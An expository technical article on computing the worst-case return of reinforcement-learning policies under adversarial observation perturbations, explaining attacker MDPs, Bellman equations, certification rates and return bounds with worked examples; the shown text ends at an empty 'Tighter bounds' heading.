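# Worst-case return under observation attacks and why computing it requires the environment's dynamics

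## Observation attacks, returns and access to the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in an observation of the world and outputs an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Such policies play video games and control robots, and researchers have tried them on driving. Because a policy acts on what its sensors report, a person can make a well-trained one act badly by tampering only with its observations, such as a camera image or a position reading, which is called an observation attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual targets of attack as the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself.

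A natural measure of the harm from observation attacks is the lowest total reward that an attacker can force on a given policy when there is a limit on how much each observation can be altered. This worst-case return depends on the environment as well as the policy. A false reading that makes a car steer left does no damage in an empty car park but a great deal beside a wall, so assessing the harm requires some knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Methods for computing or bounding the worst-case return differ mainly in how much of that knowledge they require.

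### A car with a faulty position sensor

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework that several later papers adopt. Its first example is a car that reads its location from GPS and plans a route to a goal.

Without an attacker, the car's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the car is in some state s, here its true position. It takes an action a, such as steering left, collects a reward, and arrives in a new state s'. The dynamics p(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The MDP also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away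 counts for about a third of the same reward now.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a when the observation is s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with the reward received t steps after the start multiplied by γ^t. Both the policy and the dynamics can be random, so the quantity of interest is usually the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

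When an attacker corrupts the car's GPS, the policy receives a false position, ν(s), instead of the true position, s, and picks its action from π(·|ν(s)). The attack does not move the car, so the next state depends on that action and the true state s. Zhang and colleagues call an MDP with this kind of attacker a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An attack on a video game fits the same description if it changes the pixels on the screen but does not move the objects in the game's memory.

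The definition limits the attacker to a perturbation set B(s), the observations it may show when the true state is s. Without this limit, the problem would be trivial. B(s) usually contains every observation within a distance ε of the true state, where ε is the per-step budget. For a GPS receiver, ε might be the largest error its specification allows. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues scale pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255, so the attacker can shift each pixel by one brightness level.

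Research on robust MDPs uses similar terms for a different problem. In a robust MDP, the policy sees the true state, and the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. This suits questions about a robot whose mass or limb length has changed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats attacks on the dynamics as a separate family. A guarantee against observation attacks does not imply one against attacks on the dynamics, or vice versa.

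### What the attacker may do

Most of the literature assumes that the attacker sees the true state at every step. A real attacker may have little more information than the car, but the assumption is conservative because a policy earns at least as much return against a less-informed attacker with the same B(s).

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's rule ν depends only on the current state, is deterministic and does not change over time. Many published attacks fit this description, because they compute the false observation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. Ruling out randomness does not weaken the attacker, since Zhang and colleagues prove that some deterministic attacker does at least as well as any random one. Finally, the policy is fixed, meaning that it has finished training and does not adapt. In the basic version, it also has no memory of earlier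 observations that could help it spot an implausible reading.

Other papers relax some of these assumptions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker use the whole history of the episode and replace the per-step limit with a budget B for the whole episode, so that the square root of the summed squares of all the perturbations must not exceed B. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, also limit the whole sequence of perturbations together. Such an attacker can save its whole budget for the moment that matters, so it needs memory to track how much is left. The two types of budget are not directly comparable. An attacker that uses a full per-step budget of ε (in the same Euclidean measure) for 100 steps uses a total of 10ε,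 because the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. An episode budget of 10ε allows that attack, but it also allows a single perturbation of size 10ε.

### The worst case as a minimum

With these pieces the worst-case return of a policy π has a short definition:

worst-case return = min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with ν(s) in B(s) for every state s.

In the expectation, each step samples the action aₜ from the policy π(·|ν(sₜ)) and then the next state from the dynamics p(·|sₜ,aₜ). The attacker changes only the first distribution, but each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, so the minimum must be computed using both distributions together.

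For example, a car might earn a reward of 1 for each step on the road, over ten steps without discounting, so that its return without an attacker is 10. At a bend it reaches in the fourth step, some permitted reading makes it steer left when it should keep right. Everywhere else, the policy picks the same action for every permitted reading. If there is a wall to the left of the bend, the car hits it, the episode ends and the return is 3. If there is instead a lay-by that leads back to the road one step later whatever the car does, the car loses only one reward and its return is 9. Only the dynamics differ between the two cases; the policy, the permitted readings and the mistaken action are the same. An analyst therefore could not tell from the neural network alone whether the worst-case return is 3 or 9.

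The minimum also ranges over many attackers. Ten positions with three permitted readings each already allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different rules ν. Rather than try every rule, researchers treat the attacker as the decision-maker in an MDP whose actions are the false observations, and solve that MDP.

### Exact values, upper bounds and lower bounds

Papers on this subject report similar-looking numbers that measure different things. A few are exact worst-case returns. Most of the others come from attacks, which give upper bounds on the worst-case return. If a permitted attacker reduces the return to 700, the worst-case return is 700 or lower.

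Zhang and colleagues' results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how loose an upper bound on the worst-case return can be. They trained a policy with PPO, a standard algorithm, and ran it for 50 episodes under each of several attacks with the same budget. The average return was 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 under random noise. It fell to 1,799 under an attack that used the value estimates learned during training, and to 1,505 under one that looked for the observation that changes the policy's action most. The strongest single attack, which first estimates from sampled episodes how much future reward each action is worth, lowered it to 779, and a combination of the last two attacks lowered it to 734. If the experiment had tested only random noise, the policy would have looked fairly robust. The worst-case return is at most about 734, allowing for sampling error over 50 episodes,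 and could be much lower. An attack can also fail to lower the return at all. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the ordinary policy averaged 5,271 in clean episodes and 5,648 under random noise, although the clean scores varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

A lower bound on the worst-case return needs a proof, because an untried attack may reduce the return further than any that were tested. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a return certificate as a number that the return cannot fall below under any permitted perturbation at any step. The proof often covers a modified policy, such as one that adds random noise to its own observations, and the certificate then does not hold for the original policy. Kumar and colleagues certify the expected return, as in the definition above, whereas Li and colleagues certify a quantity that also penalises variation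 between episodes.

When the two bounds meet, they give the exact worst-case return. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary policy that won 21 to 0 in every clean game scored −21 in every game under attack. The rules allow no lower score, so this attack found the worst case. CROP provides a less trivial example, in which the certified return exactly equalled the return under attack for a wide range of budgets. Where a gap remains, the attack may be weak or the proof loose, and the size of the gap does not show which. Wu and colleagues also found policies with the same return under attack but very different certificates, so ranking policies by attack results alone can hide differences in what an analyst can prove about them.

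Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, correctly describe the return under the optimal attacker as a lower bound on what the policy can receive, since that return is the worst case. The attackers they train with neural networks only approximate the optimal one, as they acknowledge by putting "optimal" in quotation marks. The returns under those attackers are therefore upper bounds on the worst case.

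### Certificates for a single step

Many proofs in this literature give per-step certificates, which cover a single state rather than the return. In CROP, the certificate is a radius around the true observation. If the false observation lies within it, the policy picks the same action as it would without the attack. For a robot whose actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the certificate instead limits how far the action can move.

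These are statements about the policy's network. They do not involve p(s'|s,a), so they take comparatively little computation, but for the same reason they do not extend to the return unless they cover every step of an episode. A per-step analysis gives the same result on the two roads above, with every position passing except the bend.

How much a changed action lowers the return depends on the states it leads to. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is far away or moving off. A count of changed actions does not distinguish these cases. Disturbing more actions can also do the policy less harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small grid in which the path to a reward of +1 and the path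 to a penalty of −1 pass through the same cell, and both require moving right there. An attacker who disturbs the action at every step also pushes the agent off the path to the penalty. The most damaging attacker leaves the action in the shared cell unchanged, and understanding why requires knowing the grid's layout.

### Four grades of access to the environment

The most access to the environment an analyst can have is an explicit model of it, with the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) and the rewards in a form that permits calculation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) evaluate a policy under its strongest attacker using a procedure that requires such a model, because it sums over every possible next state, weighting each by its probability.

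The next grade of access is a simulator that the analyst can put into a chosen state, then return to that state to try another action. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) assumes this grade, in which one can simulate the transition from any state under any action. If the environment is deterministic, one call to the simulator gives all there is to know about that state and action, so the simulator is as good as a written model over the states it visits. If the environment involves chance, each call gives one sample, and the analyst can only estimate the probabilities.

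An analyst who has only sampled episodes can run the policy from the start, alter its observations if necessary, and record what happens, but cannot return to a chosen state. This access is enough to train the learned attackers of Zhang and colleagues (2021), which improve by playing against the policy and environment together as one black box. It is also enough for the certificate of Kumar and colleagues, which uses the total rewards of episodes with added noise. Testing a real car on a real road allows this level of access at best, and each bad episode may destroy a car.

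At the lowest grade, the analyst has the policy but no access to the environment. The analyst can still measure or prove properties of the policy's network, for example with per-step certificates, because this doesn't require knowing what the actions do. A model fitted to recorded episodes falls between this grade and the higher ones. It allows the same calculations as a written model, but its errors carry over into the result.

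Access to the policy's internals is a separate requirement from access to the environment. The learned attackers from 2021 need many episodes in the environment but don't need to see the policy's weights or gradients. A per-step proof for a particular network typically requires the weights, but can be done without running any episodes.

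## A small finite environment in which the worst case is solved exactly

An analyst can compute a policy's worst-case return exactly if they have a written model of the environment and can list all of its states. A fixed policy and the environment together turn the attacker's false observation into a next state, so they form an MDP in which the attacker chooses the observations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that an optimal policy for this attacker's MDP is also the strongest attack on the original policy. Russo and Proutiere (2019) had already set out the same construction in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

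### The attacker's MDP

The attacker's MDP has the same states and the same discount factor as the original environment. In true state s, the attacker's action is to show an observation ŝ from B(s). The policy then picks action a with probability π(a|ŝ), and the environment moves on from the true state s. Adding up over the actions gives the attacker's transition probabilities:

p̂(s'|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s,a).

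The false observation appears only in the policy's term, and the true state appears only in the environment's term. Suppose a certain reading makes a car steer left with probability 0.7, and steering left at this bend always makes it hit the wall. An attacker who shows the car that reading makes it hit the wall with probability at least 0.7. The exact probability depends on what the other actions do at that bend.

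The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Writing this down takes a little care, because Zhang and colleagues let the reward R(s,a,s') depend on the action, and the attacker does not choose the action. It chooses only the reading. Its reward for a move from s to s' is therefore an average over the actions that could have caused the move, weighted by how likely each one was:

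R̂(s,ŝ,s') = − [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')] / [Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s,a)].

For example, a policy might choose between two actions with equal probability. The first always leads to s' and gives a reward of 3, and the second leads to s' half the time and gives a reward of 0. If the process arrives in s', the probability that the policy took the first action is 2/3, so the average reward is 2 and the attacker receives −2. In Russo and Proutiere's version, the reward depends only on the state and the action, and the formula shortens to −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) r(s,a).

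The computation must also keep the attacker within B(s). Zhang and colleagues let the attacker pick any state as the false observation but give it a large negative reward C for picking one outside B(s). C must be low enough that no later gain can make up for it. If the policy's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, any C below −10 will do, because an attacker that uses only permitted observations never gets a return below −10. Russo and Proutiere leave the forbidden observations out of the attacker's options, which has the same effect.

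The construction also extends to other cases. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, split each time step into four so that one attacker can tamper with the true state, the observation, the action and the reward in turn. They also allow the policy a limited memory, in which case the states of the attacker's MDP must include the same portion of the history.

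### The Bellman equation and where the dynamics enter

Let V(s) be the worst-case return of an episode that starts in state s. A Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Here it reads:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')].

The term in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state onward. The two sums average this term over the policy's possible actions and the possible next states, and the attacker picks the reading that makes the average lowest.

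The equation replaces the minimum over whole attack rules ν with a separate minimum in each state. This works because the attacker's choice of reading in one state does not restrict its choice in any other, and because what it can achieve from s' does not depend on how the process got there. With ten positions and three readings each, there are therefore only 30 position-reading pairs to evaluate instead of 59,049 rules. The first condition fails if the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, so the analyst then has to include the remaining budget in the state.

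In the equation, the dynamics p weight the next states and R gives the immediate reward. Both also affect V(s'), which sums up every later step. The policy supplies π(a|ŝ), and the analyst sets B(s) and γ. Someone with only the policy could list the action distributions the attacker can cause in each state, but could not tell which is worst. If the policy always picks the same action for the same reading, the list is a set of actions. Russo and Proutiere show that in this case a false reading's value to the attacker depends only on the action it produces.

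V appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst starts with any table of guesses, one per state, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next table. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts from zeros and repeats this update for all states until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold.

The procedure works because each sweep brings any two tables closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in every state. For a given reading ŝ, the rewards cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, leaving γ times a weighted average of the differences between the tables. That average cannot exceed d, so the two results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over readings preserves this bound, because the reading that gives the lowest result under one table gives a result at most γd higher under the other, and the minimum there is no higher than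 that. Each sweep is therefore a contraction, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one table satisfies the equation and the sweeps approach it from any starting point. If returns lie between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, then 66 sweeps from a table of zeros bring every value to within 0.01 of its exact value.

The convergence argument assumes nothing about p except that the probabilities add up to one, so it holds in every finite environment with γ below 1. But each number in the table that the sweeps converge to depends on the actual p and R.

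### Three states, worked through

An environment has three states, X, Y and Z, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The episode starts in X. In X, action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in X, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and moves it to Z. The agent then stays in Z, where every action gives a reward of 0. The policy chooses a when the observation is X and b when it is Y. The attacker can show either X or Y when the true state is X, but only Z when the true state is Z. Neither X nor Z leads to Y, so the agent observes Y only when the attacker shows it in place of X.

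Without an attacker the policy stays in X and its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. With the attacker, V(Z) is 0 and the equation for X becomes:

V(X) = min(1 + 0.9·V(X), 0.9 + 0.9·V(Z)) = min(1 + 0.9·V(X), 0.9).

The 1 and the standalone 0.9 are rewards given by R, and the 0.9 multiplying V is the discount factor. The dynamics determine that V(X) follows the true reading and V(Z) follows the false one.

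The solution is V(X) = 0.9. Substituting it into the equation gives 1.81 for the true reading and 0.9 for the false one, and the minimum is 0.9, as required. The clean return of 10 does not satisfy the equation, because the minimum of 10 and 0.9 is 0.9. The attacker shows Y once, at the first step, and the policy loses 9.1. Only 0.1 of this loss occurs at the attacked step, and the other 9 is what the policy would have earned afterwards in X. If b led back to X, the same false reading would do far less damage.

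In this example the values converge in one sweep. A starting guess of 0 gives min(1, 0.9) = 0.9, and a starting guess of 10 gives min(10, 0.9) = 0.9. Convergence is usually more gradual, as it is for a slightly different policy that plays a or b with equal probability on seeing Y. The clean return of this policy is still 10, since it never sees Y without an attacker. Showing Y is worth half of 1 + 0.9·V(X) plus half of 0.9, or 0.95 + 0.45·V(X). Setting this equal to V(X) gives a worst-case return of 0.95/0.55, about 1.73.

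| Sweep | V(X) with no attacker | Worst case, policy plays b on seeing Y | Worst case, policy plays a or b equally on seeing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.9 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.9 | 1.73 |

Each sweep multiplies the error in the no-attacker column by exactly 0.9, the slowest convergence that the contraction argument permits. It multiplies the error in the last column by 0.45, because under attack the process leaves X half the time and the later values then no longer matter.

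Zhang and colleagues (2020) solve a three-state example of their own, with γ = 0.99 and an attacker who can show the policy any state in place of the true one. In each state, one of two actions earns the reward, and the right action in the first state is the wrong one in the other two. The best policy without an attacker earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. Under attack, its return is 0 from every starting state, because the attacker can always show it a state for which it picks the wrong action. A policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 ignores the state it is shown, so its return is 50 with or without the attacker. It is therefore worse than the first policy when there is no attacker, but better in the worst case.

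### A perfect policy that walks into traps

Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the same calculation to a gridworld, a map of square cells that an agent moves through. Reaching the target cell gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, while running into a trap cell gives −1 each time. The attacker may report a cell next to the agent's true one, in any of the four directions. They first computed the best policy without an attacker using policy iteration, a standard exact method. With this policy, the agent reaches the target. They then solved the attacker's MDP for the same policy. Under the resulting attack, the agent never reaches the target and repeatedly runs into a trap.

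Zhang and colleagues probably solved for the attacker with discounting but reported the agent's return without it. The paper sets γ = 0.9 for both the agent and the attacker, yet gives the return under this attack as minus infinity. With that discount factor, even a penalty of 1 at every step would add up to only −10, or about −5.3 if the agent had to step out of the trap before entering it again and so was penalized at most every second step. The plain sum of the rewards drops by 1 with each penalty and has no lower bound. The paper also gives the clean score as +1, and with discounting a target several steps away would be worth less than that. The difference matters because at γ = 1 the contraction argument no longer applies and an endless episode may have no finite worst case.

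Zhang and colleagues use the gridworld to separate two kinds of weakness. A neural network that reads an image can misidentify what is in it, and many published attacks exploit this by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The gridworld policy is not a neural network but a table that lists the best possible action for each cell. The attack still works because neighbouring cells often call for different actions, so an observation that is off by one cell can lead the agent to take the wrong one. The table already matches the optimal policy, so copying that policy more accurately can't reduce the loss, but a policy that remembers its earlier readings can avoid nearly all of it on this map.

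If the traps gave a reward of 0 instead of −1, the attacker could do no worse than keep the same policy from reaching the target, for a return of 0.

McMahan and colleagues solve a second gridworld exactly, this one with a time limit that keeps the undiscounted return finite. The grid is 10 by 10 and the game lasts 20 steps. The agent earns 1 when it enters the far corner and 1 for each further step it stays there, and it loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The corner is 18 moves away, so the best policy scores 3. The attacker can act only in two regions of the grid, but there it can report any cell as the agent's position. The strongest observation attack lowers the score from 3 to −100, equivalent to entering lava five times.

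An attacker who can replace the agent's actions in the same regions lowers the score further, to −160. This is probably because false readings can trigger only actions that the policy already takes somewhere on the grid, while direct control can force any action. McMahan and colleagues also found a policy that passes between the two regions. It also scores 3 without an attacker, and it still scores 3 under the strongest attack. The two policies therefore have the same clean score but exact worst cases 103 points apart, even though the map and the attacker's powers are the same.

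### What the calculation costs

The computation is negligible for grids of this size. In the algorithm as Zhang and colleagues (2020) write it, one sweep goes through every combination of true state, permitted reading, action and next state. With 100 cells, five readings per cell and five actions, that makes 100 × 5 × 5 × 100, or 250,000 small calculations. The inner sum over next states does not depend on the reading, so the analyst can compute it once for each state and action and reuse it for all the readings, which reduces the total to 52,500.

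With this reduction, the computation per sweep grows in about the same way as in value iteration, the standard method of finding a best policy by repeated sweeps. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025), a paper on manipulation in blockchains, gives value iteration's computation per sweep as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and notes that this can make large problems impractical to solve. McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker who fully knows the environment and the policy can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

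With images, the attacker's MDP becomes too large to write out. Programs that play Atari games commonly shrink the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An attacker who can leave each pixel alone or move it one brightness level up or down has up to 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ images to choose from at every step, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Russo and Proutiere point out that the attacker's MDP has about as many actions as states, which makes it much harder than an ordinary game with a handful of moves. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a paper on more efficient attacks, likewise notes that earlier methods, which treat the policy as part of the environment, can find the optimal attacker in principle but may become intractable when the state space is large.

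An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and under a deterministic policy a false image affects the return only through the action it produces. If we could prove which actions the attacker can make the network choose in each state, the minimum would run over at most 18 candidates rather than every possible false image. The equation would still need a value for every true state that the game can reach, and the number of these states grows quickly with the length of the episode.

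Russo and Proutiere suggest simplifying Pong differently, by describing the game with the positions of the ball and the two paddles and letting the attacker falsify those positions. This makes the problem much smaller, but it also changes what the attacker can do, because many altered images don't correspond to any position of the ball. For most games and robots, researchers settle for an approximate attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

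Listing every state is still possible for short stretches of a real Atari game. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) did this for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. They listed every state that can be reached within 12 decisions of 30 frames each and merged the states that behave alike. They solved a harder problem than the attacker's MDP, since their policy also adapts to the attacker, and solving it took 2.07 seconds. The attacker could show only screens that belong to real states of the game, so they did not have to consider the very large number of possible altered images.

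Twelve such decisions cover about six seconds of a game that lasts over two minutes, and longer stretches soon take a lot of time and memory to solve. On randomly generated games with four actions, Kaplowitz and colleagues needed 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory to solve for ten decisions, and every two additional decisions multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30.

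## What the policy alone can and cannot tell about the worst case

Every calculation in the previous section used the transition probabilities, but many analysts have only the trained policy and some recordings of it working normally. That is enough to determine the exact worst-case return for some policies, but not for others, whatever method the analyst uses.

### Two environments with identical clean episodes

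In the three-state example, showing Y in state X makes the policy play b, which pays 0.9 and moves the agent to Z for good, so the worst-case return is 0.9. Now change one transition, so that b still pays 0.9 but leaves the agent in X. The equation for X becomes:

V(X) = min(1 + 0.9·V(X), 0.9 + 0.9·V(X)).

A false reading now lowers the policy's reward by 0.1 and has no later consequences. The attacker's best plan is to show Y at every step, which gives the policy a reward of 0.9 each time and a worst-case return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

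The policy and its per-step analysis are the same in both environments. In each, the attacker can change the action in X but not in Z. Clean episodes are also the same, because the policy sees X, plays a, collects a reward of 1 and stays in X forever. A recording of clean episodes therefore never contains action b, however long it runs.

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) write the loss exactly as 1/(1−γ) times the average shortfall of the actions taken under attack. The shortfall of an action is how much lower the return would be if the policy took that action once and then carried on without an attacker. For b in X, it is 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 in the original environment and 10 − (0.9 + 9) = 0.1 in the altered one. The average weights each state by the share of discounted time the agent spends there under attack. For X, that share is 0.1 in the original environment, since the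 agent leaves after one step, and 1 in the altered one. The losses are therefore 10 × 0.1 × 9.1 = 9.1 and 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1. Both the shortfall and the weight depend on where b leads. Chen and colleagues note that computing the weights accurately generally requires the dynamics, and that the alternative is to estimate the weights from episodes run under attack.

The worst-case return can also lie anywhere between 0.9 and 9. If b leads back to X with probability q and to Z otherwise, the worst-case return is 0.9/(1 − 0.9q), which rises from 0.9 to 9 as q goes from 0 to 1. The range is wider if the analyst also doesn't know the reward for b, only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If b gives reward r and leaves the agent in X, the worst-case return is 10r, which can be anything from 0 to 10. Zero is the lowest return possible and 10 is the clean return, so the analyst has learned nothing about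 the worst case.

This proves that no method can compute the worst-case return of every policy from the policy, the perturbation sets and clean episodes. Such a method would have to give different answers in the two environments from the same inputs. Faster computers and longer recordings do not help. Any lower bound proved from these inputs must hold in both environments, so it cannot exceed 0.9. Likewise, any upper bound must be at least 9.

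The argument does not prove that the analyst needs a complete model of the environment. The only missing fact here is what happens after b in X. A single episode in which the attacker shows Y would supply it, as would adding noise to the observations so that the policy sometimes misreads X without an attacker. The argument also does not cover a policy that plays every action with nonzero probability in every state it reaches. Enough clean episodes with such a policy would reveal every outcome, though very rare actions could require an enormous number of episodes.

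Attackers face a similar problem when they have only the policy. One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran on Hopper searches for the largest change in the policy's action and requires no knowledge of the environment. On Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, it lowered an ordinary policy's average return only from 4,620 to 4,469, whereas the attack based on sampled episodes lowered it to 914. On Humanoid, the two attacks lowered the return to similar levels, 1,140 and 1,036. The size of the change in the action therefore predicts the damage well in some environments but not in others.

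### When no permitted reading changes an action

The outcome of b matters only because the attacker can make the policy play b. Suppose instead that in every state the policy can reach in clean episodes, every permitted reading produces the same action as the true reading, or the same action probabilities if the policy is stochastic. Then the worst-case return equals the clean return, whatever the dynamics are.

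The proof is by induction over the steps of an episode. The attacker does not affect the starting state. If the true state at step t has the same distribution with and without the attacker, then so does the action, because no permitted reading changes it. The environment produces the reward and the next state from the true state and the action, so these also have the same distribution, and the argument repeats at step t+1. The proof requires p to be the same with and without the attacker, but it does not require knowing p.

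The condition covers only the states that clean episodes can reach, because an attacker who cannot change any action there cannot take the agent anywhere else. Those states depend on the dynamics. Without access to the environment, an analyst would have to certify every conceivable input, which is impossible for a policy that picks different actions for different inputs. If a network picks different actions for two images, an analyst can turn one image into the other by changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time. At some step the action changes, so an attacker allowed one brightness level can change the action on the image just before that step if it ever appears in the game. In practice, analysts therefore run clean episodes and certify the states that come up.

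One clean episode is enough if the start, the environment and the policy are all deterministic, because every clean episode is then the same. If the analyst certifies every state in that episode, no attacker can push the agent off its path, and the recorded score is the exact worst-case return. If the start is random or an opponent moves at random, the next episode may pass through states that the first one missed.

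Sampling clean episodes still gives a statistical guarantee. Until it reaches an uncertified state, an attacked episode has the same distribution as a clean one, so the probability h of reaching such a state is the same under every attacker. An attacker can lower the expected return by at most h times the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If 50 independent clean episodes contain no uncertified state, h is below about 5.8% with 95% confidence.

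The induction fails at the first uncertified step. From then on, the agent may be in a state that no clean episode visits, where the certificates for the rest of the recorded episode do not apply. In the original three-state environment, the single uncertified state X lowers the policy's return by 9.1 out of 10, even though Z is certified. To say anything about the return after such a step, the analyst has to follow every action the attacker could cause, which requires a simulator.

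### Certification rates on four Atari games

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the condition holds for policies that play Atari games. They used DQN, a standard algorithm in which a network scores each action and the policy takes the highest-scoring one. To certify a state, they computed an upper limit on how far any other action's score could exceed the chosen action's, over all permitted images. If the limit is zero or lower for every other action, the choice cannot change. An exact calculation would have been slow, so they used convex relaxation, which loosens the constraints that describe the network until the problem is easy to solve. The relaxation can only overstate what the attacker can do, so an uncertified action may still be safe.

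They also trained networks with a penalty on this limit, a method they called SA-DQN. The action certification rate is the proportion of steps at which the policy's action is certified. The table gives results over 50 episodes per game for an attacker who can change each pixel by one brightness level. The attack searches for a harmful image in 50 small steps.

| Game | Certified actions | Average clean return | Average return under attack |
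|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

The attack did no measurable damage in any of the four games. In Pong, the certificates cover every frame, so 21 is the exact worst-case return for the starting conditions tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that Pong starts at random and nobody can list all the starts. If the 50 episodes were independent samples, then by the argument above, we can be 95% confident that the expected loss over all starts is at most 5.8% of the 42-point range of scores, and so that the expected return under any permitted attacker is at least about 18.6.

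In BankHeist, 98.4% of steps are certified, which leaves about one uncertified step in 62. If the uncertified steps are spread evenly, the induction fails early in most episodes. In RoadRunner, it fails at more than half of all steps. These rates give no useful return certificate for either game, and a better attack might produce a much lower score.

A certification rate of zero is compatible with almost any result under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of SA-DQN by searching for harmful images instead of using convex relaxation. In Pong, this version and an ordinary DQN policy both had a certification rate of 0%. Under a 10-step attack, the SA-DQN version still won every game 21 to 0, while the ordinary policy lost every game.

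Certified policies can also score lower in clean episodes. In Freeway, the certified policy scores 30 and the ordinary one scores 34, although the ordinary one drops to 0 under attack. The setting is also fairly easy. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that these policies see one frame at a time, whereas Atari agents usually see the last four. Later work, such as *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), uses the same rate to measure certified robustness.

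For a robot with continuous actions, almost any change in the reading changes the motor torques slightly, so the condition essentially never holds. Zhang and colleagues left deriving a limit on the return from a limit on the torques for future work, because it requires knowing how the environment responds to a slightly different torque.

### A bound from the change in action probabilities

When actions can change a little, the policy still gives some information about the loss. Zhang and colleagues measure the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities on the true reading and those on the false one. If a policy steers left with probability 0.7 on the true reading and 0.6 on the false one, and otherwise steers right, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two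 readings never lead to the same action.

Let δ be the largest distance that any permitted reading can cause in any state. Theorem 5 of their paper states that, from every starting state,

clean return − worst-case return ≤ α·δ, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·max|R|.

Here max|R| is the largest reward in absolute value. The formula does not include the dynamics, so the analyst needs only the policy, the discount factor and a limit on the rewards.

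The constant α is large. If max|R| is 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.9/0.01) = 182 at γ = 0.9 and 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 10 at γ = 0.9 or 100 at γ = 0.99, so the bound gives no information once δ passes 10/182 (about 5.5%) or 100/19,802 (about 0.5%), respectively. For a policy whose torques follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, moving the average torque by only an eighth of a standard deviation produces a distance of 5%. For a deterministic policy, δ is 1 if the attack can change the action in at least one state.

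The theorem uses a result from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that bounds the difference in return between any two policies in the same environment. That result applies because a policy under a fixed attack behaves like another policy, which acts in state s as the original would on observing ν(s). The bound has one term for the different rewards the two policies collect in the same states, and another for the different states they visit.

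Achiam and colleagues divide the reward term by 1−γ, but the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not. They apparently dropped the factor when they adapted the result. Restoring it makes α equal to 2·max|R|/(1−γ)², which is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The correction is small, but without it the bound can fail. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and stays in state X, while action b gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where every later reward is −1. A false reading raises the probability of b from 0 to 1%. At γ = 0.9, the return falls from 10 to 8.165, a loss of 1.835. The bound is only 1.82 with the published constant and 2 with the corrected one. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the published constant is always large enough.

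### Tighter bounds

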